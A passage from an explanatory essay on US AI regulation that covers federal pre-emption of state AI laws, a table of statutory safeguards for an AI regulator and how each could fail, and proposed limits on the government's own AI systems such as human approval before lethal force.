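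Pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, also limits state regulators. Congress can forbid states to go further than federal law, or set a minimum and let them add to it. The November version of the FRONTIER Act would set a minimum, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

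A single national rule is cheaper to follow, but letting states regulate too provides a backup if the federal regulator is captured or does nothing. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president can't override a valid state law by order alone. States can't regulate the Pentagon's systems, however, so only federal law can do that.

### Safeguards

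The table lists safeguards that a legislature could write into the regulator's statute.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Punishing a developer for its opinions | Officials keep the wording vague |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Acting on a mistake or a rival's claim | Officials classify the reasons |
| Quick judicial review | Keeping an unlawful order in force | Judges defer to claims about national security |
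| Independent funding | Starving the agency of money | Its own director refuses the money |
| Expiry dates | Keeping powers after the need has passed | Legislators renew them without debate |
| Rules for the state's own systems | Exempting the most dangerous uses | Commanders grant themselves waivers |

Independent funding may not protect an agency if the president can choose its leader. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, so Congress doesn't have to approve it each year. But in February 2025, the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had appointed, announced that he would not take the next payment. An agency therefore also needs leaders the president can't easily replace. That protection is uncertain in the US, where the Supreme Court in 2025 let Trump remove members of several supposedly independent agencies while those members challenged their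 dismissals.

Expiry dates have worked at least once. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when the law behind the programme was about to expire. But legislators debated the programme only because Snowden had told the public about it. An AI regulator should therefore have to publish how often it uses each power, and against whom, before Congress votes on renewal.

Rules for the government's own AI systems would also help with disputes like Anthropic's. Congress could prohibit AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans and require human approval before an AI system uses lethal force, then let inspectors with security clearances check the logs. Elected officials would set the limits, as the Pentagon says they should. The limits would apply to every supplier, so the government could not avoid them by switching to a more obliging company.
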